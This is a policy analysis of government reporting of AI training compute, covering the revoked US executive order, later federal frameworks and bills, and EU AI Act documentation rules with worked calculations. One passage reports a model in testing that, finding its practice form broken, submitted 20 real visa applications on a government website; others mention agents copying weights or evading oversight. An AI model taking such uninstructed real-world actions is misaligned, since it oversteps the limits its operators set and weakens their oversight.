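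The main argument for compute is that developers allocate it before training starts, so they can report it when officials need the information. An auditor can check it afterwards, and the figures are roughly comparable between companies. The Center for Data Innovation's alternative needs a trained model to test, so it could not have given BIS six months' notice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute only as a first filter, which identifies models for notification and closer scrutiny and leaves decisions about safeguards to later evaluations. The BIS draft used it in roughly this way. If the filter caught a harmless model, the company would lose some working hours. Missing a dangerous model would be more serious, but a performance test after training could catch some of those, so the two triggers work better together than either does alone.

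### How many models have passed 10^26

BIS cited Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* for its statement that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The same page projected that the largest models would pass 10^26 operations during 2024 if growth continued, and suggested that thresholds might need to rise. The projection was slightly early, as the first publicly known model above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, a month after the executive order was revoked.

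Public estimates put only three models above the proposed rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025 and gave estimates above 10^26 for two of them, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude figure is speculative, and its plausible range starts at half the threshold. A separate summary on Epoch's site adds xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, and in September 2026 still described it as the largest known training run. The true number of models is almost certainly higher, because developers have released many models since Grok 4 without publishing their training compute, and a public list cannot include secret models. BIS would have had a better count if its rule had taken effect.

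Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one), and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected between 45 and 148 models above the same threshold by the end of 2028 (90% confidence interval).

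If these forecasts are roughly right, a fixed threshold will soon cover far more models than BIS planned for. BIS could address this by raising the threshold as the largest models grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute would cover about 15 models a year, with little change over time. But a company might not know whether it had exceeded this threshold, because a competitor's largest run could be secret.

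Raising the threshold also means that more models with dangerous abilities go unreported. MIRI cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in September 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, so MIRI expected that BIS might have to lower its threshold. Officials should raise the threshold if the rule is meant to keep track of the few companies at the frontier, and lower it if the rule is meant to find every model with a certain dangerous ability.

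The Epoch and DeepMind writers mention another option, regulating the organisation instead of each model. A company whose total compute passed some limit would report on all its work, including experiments and agents running on finished models. Officials would then not have to decide where one training run ended and the next began.

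## The 2025 revocation and the federal arrangements that followed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and 448 days after President Biden signed it. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) reproduces in full. Most of that order is a list of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda, and the AI order is the 59th.

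The reasons at the top of Executive Order 14148 apply to the whole list of revoked orders. Trump accused the previous administration of "inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and singled out diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but did not mention AI. He gave a reason specific to AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, where he described certain existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". That order appears in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, a legal database entry.

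Neither order discussed compute reports. BIS estimated that the paperwork was light, so the reports were at most a low barrier. Developers may have worried more about what the follow-up questions would lead to.

### The proposed rule and the survey answers

The quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal when Trump took office. BIS had finished taking comments in October 2024, which left it about a hundred days to write a final version.

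Executive Order 14179 required three presidential advisers to review agency actions taken under the old AI order. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American "AI dominance", or propose doing so. Neither January order named the BIS proposal, and it is not clear whether BIS ever formally withdrew it. This makes little practical difference, since a proposed rule is not binding and BIS had no reason to finish a rule meant to carry out a revoked order.

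Less is known about the answers to the January 2024 survey. The January 2025 orders did not direct the Commerce Department to delete, return or keep using them. Congress wrote the confidentiality rules in section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so the revocation did not release officials from those rules. The answers have probably lost most of their value, because they described companies' plans in early 2024.

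### What the revocation removed and what it left

Trump cancelled the instruction to collect reports, but he could not cancel the power to collect them because it comes from a statute. Executive Order 14148 expressly preserved any authority that agencies have by law. BIS had surveyed other industries under section 705 long before 2023, so the new administration could have sent AI developers another compulsory survey the following day, with the same criminal penalties for ignoring it. That survey would have faced the same objections about whether AI reports serve national defence.

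The plan for reports from cloud providers had a separate legal basis, the national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on March 17, 2025, Trump confirmed that this emergency "remains in effect". He therefore ended both duties but kept their legal bases.

The statutory authority for the survey can also lapse, because Congress extends most of the Defense Production Act for a few years at a time. A future president who wanted to revive the survey would depend on those renewals.

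### How durable a reporting duty can be

The federal reporting duty ended in a day, without a vote, a public comment period or any stated assessment of whether the reports were useful. A final BIS rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review.

Even a final rule gives limited protection against reversal. On January 15, 2025, BIS published another rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of AI technology and required companies to comply from May 15. Shortly before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) announced that it was rescinding the rule and would issue a regulation to formalise this. A company could reasonably stop preparing to comply once it read the announcement.

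Repealing a statutory duty requires a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. A president who opposed the duty could still decline to enforce it, but it would remain law, and a company that ignored it would risk action by the next administration over past violations.

Easy repeal is arguably an advantage. Officials wrote the 2023 order quickly, about a fast-changing technology, and made mistakes in setting the thresholds. If Congress had put those thresholds into law, it would have had to pass an amendment to fix each one.

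This is a good argument for keeping thresholds out of statutes, but a weaker one for keeping the reporting duty out, because Congress can require reports and let an agency set the numbers. The 2023 order already worked this way, and BIS had cleared up one ambiguity in its draft without a repeal. The revocation corrected none of the order's mistakes. Easy repeal matters most to people who think the whole duty was a mistake, and they would see the January 2025 revocation as the system working properly.

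Trump issued a new AI order in June 2026, within seventeen months of the revocation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that some of its tasks resemble tasks in the order he revoked. None of these tasks requires anyone to report compute.

### Voluntary testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's successor to the AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, including agreements from May 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for telling the public about the tests.

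This is better than the 2023 arrangement in one respect, because government testers with access to a model can run the tests themselves, whereas Section 4.2 required companies to describe their own test results. But access to a model does not reveal how many operations went into training it, what hardware the company holds, or how many copies are working for its staff. Access that depends on a public release also does not cover an in-house model like Anthropic's "Model 2".

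A company that does not want to take part can decline to sign, and the agreements carry no penalty for that.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Much of it concerns the government's own computer security, but section 3 sets up a voluntary framework for advanced models. As the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out, it has these steps:

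1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
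4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May had allowed an access period of up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

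The order's trigger is measured ability, roughly as the Center for Data Innovation had asked of BIS in 2024. The order could therefore cover a small model that had learned hacking from a larger one, which the BIS rule would not have covered. But the threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens or doing AI research would not qualify on those grounds.

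The order includes no request for information about compute or internal use. The access period is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it never begins for a model that a company keeps entirely in-house. The Congressional Research Service thinks participating companies may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-team results. Officials might learn something about training compute through those questions, but only from companies that volunteered.

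Outsiders also cannot easily check what the framework calls for in practice. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the White House had decided to share the framework confidentially with a small set of companies. The confidential version could contain questions about compute that do not appear in the order.

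Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This disclaimer does not mention reporting, so a president could add a compulsory reporting duty under some other law without contradicting it. Reporting a model to the government is different from asking permission to build it.

Formally, a company that refuses to participate loses only early cooperation with the government. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which suggests that refusal can have further consequences in practice.

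Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, claimed that the government put Anthropic under export controls two hours after the company refused to withdraw a model that officials considered compromised. Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed his account. He also said that the government could use export controls against other AI companies that do not cooperate.

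That threat may make companies more forthcoming, but it is a poor substitute for a reporting duty. A company cannot know in advance what information it must provide, or by when. Export controls also restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, so they would hurt a company with customers abroad much more than one whose American employees were quietly using a model in-house.

### The October 2026 statement on incidents

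In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted real visa applications during testing. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them.

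Anthropic disclosed the incident to the State Department on October 8. The next day, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded in a statement to the news site Axios. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.) The task force said that all AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties.

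The statement probably did not create a legal duty, because a White House task force cannot impose one without legal authority, and the task force did not cite any. Three weeks earlier, a Reuters explainer carried by CNA had found no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that deceives people about its safety. A developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it under either rule.

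Jay Clayton, who heads the task force and is also director of national intelligence, seemed unsure himself. On October 17, he cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was *considering* mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, making them due in early 2027. Meanwhile, it has asked Michael to design a reporting process.

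On October 16, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents. The practices are voluntary, but they define what a company might report. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) gives the definition of a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits or oversight. Near-misses are a separate category.

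This arrangement comes closer than any other federal one since 2025 to covering internal workloads, because the practices concern training and evaluation inside the developer. But a report would describe only the episodes in which something went wrong, not how many agents the company was running or how much compute they used.

The word "uninstructed" also leaves out misuse by insiders. If three employees told a thousand copies of a model to work on a secret project, and the copies obeyed, there would be no control incident to report.

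The practices could still make internal compute easier to report, as a side effect. They include warnings about agents that copy a model's weights or run unmonitored inference. A developer needs good records of how its chips are used to notice either, and it could use the same records to write the report.

### Bills in Congress

According to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, Michael said on November 4 that the task force would publish all the laws that already apply to AI developers "in the next week or two". He presented this as an alternative to new legislation, warning that "535 legislators" might otherwise write something that "could kill the industry". The task force apparently had not published the list by November 18, when the two weeks ended. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate AI cases, but National Law Review's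 *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as a body for enforcing existing law, which has the same gap.

Several proposals in Congress would create a binding duty. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The 2023 order gave the government no power over internal use as strong as this. But the Secretary would have to know about the use before acting, and an incident report might come too late.

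A revised version of the bill could address this. Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is reworking it so that developers would also have to disclose recursive self-improvement and let auditors examine it. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build their own successors while people do little of the work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) also reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Depending on the wording, a company might have to disclose how much of its research its agents do, which would be the first federal duty aimed at routine internal work.

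Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Because these thresholds cover the size of the company as well as the model, the framework goes partway towards regulating the organisation, as the Epoch and DeepMind writers had suggested. Developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks.

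The government could block a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. These limits favor the company that drafted them, but they apply to blocking a model, and Congress could adopt the reporting duties without them.

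Senators have discussed other ways to enforce disclosure. One measure would give the job to the FTC, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). Another idea is to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials could choose to ask about internal use as part of that demand. As sponsors and the law firms have described these proposals so far, none would make companies report how they divide their compute.

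Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, after an election in which AI mattered to many voters. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate with every member voting, so at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

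## What the EU AI Act requires developers to document about training compute

The European Union's compute rules are in a statute, so no single official can cancel them. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025. Companies that released a model before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Act places the duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

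The AI Act mostly requires companies to keep a file and hand it over if officials ask, whereas the US order required them to send reports. A provider has to report a compute figure to the European Commission, the EU's executive, without being asked only when a model passes 10^25 operations.

### The file and the notice

The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the Act, lists what providers of general-purpose models must do:

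- write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office and national authorities;
- give separate documentation to "downstream" companies, which build the model into their own products;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Annex XI of the Act requires the technical documentation to cover at least the model's training compute, training time, energy consumption, architecture and data. Open-source developers are exempt from the Act's documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

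A model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume this when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. At 25% of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, that much compute costs about $22.5 million, a tenth of the cost of reaching the US threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes it outdated.

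Under *Article 52* of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it interprets this duty. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

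Companies allocate chips before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is lower, the company must keep monitoring its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, because later fine-tuning could take the total over the threshold.

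This timing is better than the BIS draft's, which would have let a company finish a 29-day run before its next notice was due. The Commission would hear within two weeks of the estimate, while the chips were still running. But the EU notice contains much less than BIS could have asked for. It gives the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and describes how the company arrived at it.

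### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notice that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations does not present systemic risk. The provider has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of what the provider of a model with systemic risk is already required to do.

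A provider's most likely argument is that its model is not among the most advanced. This argument gets easier to make each year, because the most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations used about a twenty-fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Its provider would still need to show that the model performs weakly, since better methods can make up for less compute.

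The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and that they doubted 10^25 would remain a suitable threshold. Epoch AI already listed 33 models above that threshold in mid-2025, though one provider can account for several of them.

If the Commission accepts a provider's argument, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If a provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

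### Which models need a file at all

The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, which is hard for a small developer to assess. The Commission's indicator is therefore that a model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model with one billion parameters reaches that level after training on about 17 trillion tokens. That compute costs roughly $225,000 at the rates above, so the duty to keep a file extends to models trained with far less compute than frontier models.

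The definition of a general-purpose model overrides the compute indicator when the two conflict. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it, while an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is general-purpose.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^24. The new provider has to document only its changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the notification and safety duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the threshold.

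The rule has an odd effect on large open models. Suppose a company takes one that another developer trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and trains it further with 1.5 × 10^25. That is less than a third of the original compute, so the indicator does not make the company a provider, and it need not document the work. If it had used the same amount to train its own model, it would have had to notify the Commission. The Commission could still treat the modified model as new if its abilities had changed significantly, because this threshold, too, is only an indicator.

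No such limit applies to the original provider. The Commission regards everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a chatbot and a later reasoning model built on the same base would share one running total of compute. BIS left this question open in its draft.

### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. An annex to the guidelines gives examples:

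| Compute spent on | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that is not public, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching researchers something | No |
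| Training the "teacher" model used in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

For the 10^23 indicator the Commission uses a narrower count, which includes only compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

Generated data can decide whether a provider must notify. Take again the model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, which needs 6 × 10^24 operations for its main training phase. Suppose the developer had another model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens, kept the best trillion for training, and later spent 3 × 10^24 operations on fine-tuning. Writing the tokens took 2 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter per token, so the total is:

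(6 + 2 + 3) × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25

The model is over the threshold. If the developer had counted only the trillion tokens it kept, the total would have been 9.2 × 10^24, and it would not have had to give notice.

Reinforcement-learning rollouts are not on the list, but they probably count because the developer generates them privately and then trains on them. The compute used to train a distillation teacher does not count, but the compute used for generating private data for the student with that teacher does.

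Most of this matches the Frontier Model Forum's counting method, including its treatment of abandoned work. The Commission does not count compute used on a failed branch of a model if the branch's only contribution was what researchers learnt from it.

The wording of that exclusion may become a problem because it covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This was a sensible way to describe research experiments in July 2025, but a year later Anthropic's 30,000 agents were doing some of that work. If an agent runs an experiment, learns from the result and changes the training code itself, humans may not have learnt anything. Read literally, the exclusion would not apply, and the experiment's compute would count towards the total under the general rule. The Commission probably did not intend this, and the compute would be difficult to count, but the Commission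 has said the list may change as technology evolves.

### One model counted two ways

Providers can choose how to estimate their compute. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of the peak that the chips achieve. The architecture-based method starts from the calculations the model requires. For many large language models it comes down to the usual rule of thumb:

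C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the main training phase of the example model, the architecture-based method gives:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

The developer ran 10,000 Nvidia H800 chips for 28 days, or 2.42 million seconds, at 25% of their peak. The hardware-based method gives:

10,000 × (2.42 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.25 ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

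The results match because the developer measured its utilisation correctly. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. If the developer had used that figure, the hardware-based result would have doubled to 1.2 × 10^25, and the developer would have notified the Commission about a model well under the threshold.

The Commission seems to overestimate training compute in one of its examples. Model H has one billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, from which the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 operations at 50% utilisation. It gives no token count, but the architecture-based method could produce that result only with about 108 trillion tokens, and no other model in the annex used more than 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, the result would be 2.2 × 10^23 operations and utilisation would be about 16%. With 10 trillion tokens, the result would be 6 × 10^22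 operations, which is below the 10^23 indicator that the Commission used Model H to help justify.

Other differences come from what each method leaves out:

- The six-operations rule covers training on a fixed set of tokens. A developer has to add generated data and rollouts separately.
- It suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models activate only a fraction of them, and using the full parameter count would then greatly overstate the compute.
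- Chips also repeat calculations to save memory. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, they perform about eight operations per parameter per token, and the developer has to subtract the extra two.

The Commission accepts any method that the provider honestly believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The doubled result above would fall outside that margin. But a reported total of 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold of 10^25, is acceptable if the true total is anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. A company that wants to avoid the extra duties can therefore choose assumptions that keep its reported total just below the threshold. It must record those assumptions, so the AI Office could at least question them later.

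### The Code of Practice form

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form that covers the information required by Article 53. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies outside the Code must still keep the documentation and find another way to show the Commission that they comply.

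For the AI Office, a provider completes these fields on compute:

- **Operations:** the total used for training, to at least two significant figures, and how the company measured or estimated it.
- **Training time:** the number of days, and the number of chip-days for each type of chip.
- **Training energy:** an amount in megawatt-hours. A company can enter "N/A" if its cloud or hardware supplier withholds the information it needs, but it should disclose what is missing.
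- **Inference compute:** the number of operations the model needs for a benchmark task that the company describes, such as generating 100,000 tokens.

A developer would document the example model's main training phase as 6.0 × 10^24 operations, 28 days and 280,000 H800 chip-days. Generating 100,000 tokens would take 2 × 10^16 operations.

These fields let officials check whether a company's figures are consistent. At peak speed, 280,000 chip-days would produce 2.4 × 10^25 operations, so the reported total implies 25% utilisation, which is plausible. A reported total of 10^24 would imply 4%, and officials would have good reason to ask about it. The form also includes the number of parameters and the size of the training data, so officials can repeat the architecture-based calculation. These checks would catch mistakes and careless omissions, but not a company that changed all the figures consistently,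 because the company supplies all of them.

Signatories must update the documentation when the information changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. An investigator in 2035 could therefore look up how a company described a 2026 model when it was released.

### Who receives which figures

The AI Office receives information from the completed form only when it requests particular items. It must state its legal basis and purpose and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities must go through the AI Office, and they get less precise figures.

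| Recipient | Information about training compute | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Operations to two significant figures, days, chip-days, energy | On request |
| National authorities | Operations to the nearest power of ten, a range for training time, energy | On request, through the AI Office |
| Commission | Estimated operations and the method | Unasked, within two weeks, for models above 10^25 |
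| Downstream companies | None | Not applicable |
| The public | None | Not applicable |

Downstream companies get other information without asking. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* requires at least the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. On the form, these companies see only a range for the number of parameters.

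When training compute is left out, a company that modifies a model lacks the figure it needs to tell whether the one-third rule makes it a provider. If the company cannot find or estimate that figure, the Commission's fallback is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

The public gets the summary of training content. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026), for example, last updated its summary for the Apertus 1.5 models in July 2026. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections. A reader could infer from the list that a model had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, but not by how much. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation.

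Officials had made little visible use of the compute figures by the end of 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes questions about safety, security and outside evaluations, as well as requests to more than 30 companies about copyright and missing training summaries, but does not mention training compute. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties.

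### What the file reveals about internal work

The file describes how a company made a model but contains very little about what the company does with it afterwards. It has no field for the number of copies running, the compute they use, or which employees and agents use them. It does have a field for intended uses, but companies fill it in from their instructions, terms and marketing material, which are all written for customers.

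The inference field gives the compute needed for one standard task, which a reader could easily mistake for the total compute a company uses to run the model. A company would report the same number whether it kept 30,000 agents running all day or had switched the model off. The drafters included the field because Annex XI covers the model's energy consumption. They limited it to a benchmark because actual energy use during inference depends on more than the model.

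The EU total probably also omits most of a large developer's R&D compute spending. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The EU total would cover somewhat more than that, since it also includes compute used to generate data, but it would omit evaluations and most experiments.

Internal inference appears in the file when a company uses it to produce training data. The company counts that compute in the new model's total and must describe the "models and methods used to generate synthetic data". If Anthropic had used its unreleased "Model 2" to write training text for a public version of Claude, the description should mention it, and the AI Office could learn about the internal model by asking for that description. If Anthropic had used Model 2 only to write software or plan research, the public model's file would not have to mention it.

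The same is true if a handful of employees run thousands of copies of a released model on a private project. Unless they train the model further, every entry in its file stays accurate, so the company has no reason to update it. The Code's safety chapter is broader. The law firm Kennedys summarises it as calling for a risk framework that covers models a company is developing or using, as well as those on the market. But such a framework describes the company's procedures for managing risk and does not record what its chips were doing.

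The Commission could add to the required documentation without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend Annex XI as technology develops. A field for the compute a provider uses each year to run each model internally would be short and fairly easy to complete. A company might object that the Act calls for documentation "of the model", not of the company's own use of it. The Commission could reasonably answer that Annex XI already covers energy consumption, which depends partly on use.

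## Whether the EU rules reach internal models, and how they are enforced

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. It is not obvious whether a company does this if it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and lets only its own staff use it. California's legislators explicitly mentioned internal use in SB 53, but the EU's did not do so in the AI Act. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, treats the question as open.

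### What counts as placing a model on the market

A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Most readers would take this to mean that someone outside the company gets the model.

The Act covers AI systems more broadly than general-purpose models. A system is a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as an interface and tools. The Act applies when a company puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU, but it does not use that phrase for general-purpose models. An in-house coding agent can therefore be a covered system even though lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers the model inside it. The duties to document and report training compute fall under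 the rules for models.

Under Recital 97, the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Judges use them to interpret the law's articles but cannot use them to override an article.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list examples of placing a model on the market. These include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Each case still needs its own assessment.

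### The research exclusions

Article 2 contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development. A general-purpose model that also writes software or drafts contracts would not qualify.

The meaning of "scientific" is less clear. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as controlled laboratory work using less than a tonne of a substance a year and counts scaling up a production process as product research. By analogy, training a small model to be deceptive in order to study deception would be scientific research. Using a model to improve the company's next commercial model would be product research, which Article 2(6) does not exempt.

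The analogy is sensible, but a court could choose a different one. Pistillo notes that in EU data protection law, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. If a court adopted that view, a developer could claim the exemption for a model it built only to automate AI research, one of the internal uses that most worries outsiders.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. This clearly covers experiments, but a developer might also try to apply it to agents that have been planning those experiments every day for a year. Pistillo argues that the exclusion ends when the company starts using the system in-house, because the system is then in service.

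Neither exclusion helps a company much if it intends to release the model. The provider of a model with systemic risk must manage its risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the start of the main pre-training run. Many internal models are awaiting release. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo cites a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that developers' best internal models are on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

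The duty to notify is less clear, because the European Commission describes it in an FAQ as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that has not decided whether to release a model could argue that it has nothing to report yet.

### Two examples

Suppose a company with some staff in the EU trains two models in separate pre-training runs, using 5 × 10^25 operations for each, and releases neither. One is a coding model that writes most of the software for the company's public chatbot. The other is a research model that plans experiments for a few senior researchers, and no current product depends on it.

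| Reading of the Act | Coding model | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Only supply to outsiders counts | Not covered | Not covered |
| Essential internal processes also count (European Commission) | Covered if its work is essential to the chatbot | Not covered unless its use affects people's rights in the EU |
| Building a model into an in-house system counts (Pistillo) | Covered, unless recital 97 excludes it | Covered, unless recital 97 excludes it |
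| Any business use in the EU counts | Covered | Covered |

The narrowest reading, that internal use never counts, is hard to reconcile with recital 97, which excludes only inessential internal use. Legislators would have had no reason to limit the exclusion this way if no internal use counted. A company could reply that a recital cannot add a duty that is missing from the articles.

The Commission's reading depends on the word "essential", which the guidelines do not define. A model that screens customers' messages for misuse clearly qualifies if the chatbot cannot run safely without it. The coding model is a less clear case, since the company could argue that its programmers would manage without it, only more slowly. That argument gets weaker as the programmers write less of the code themselves.

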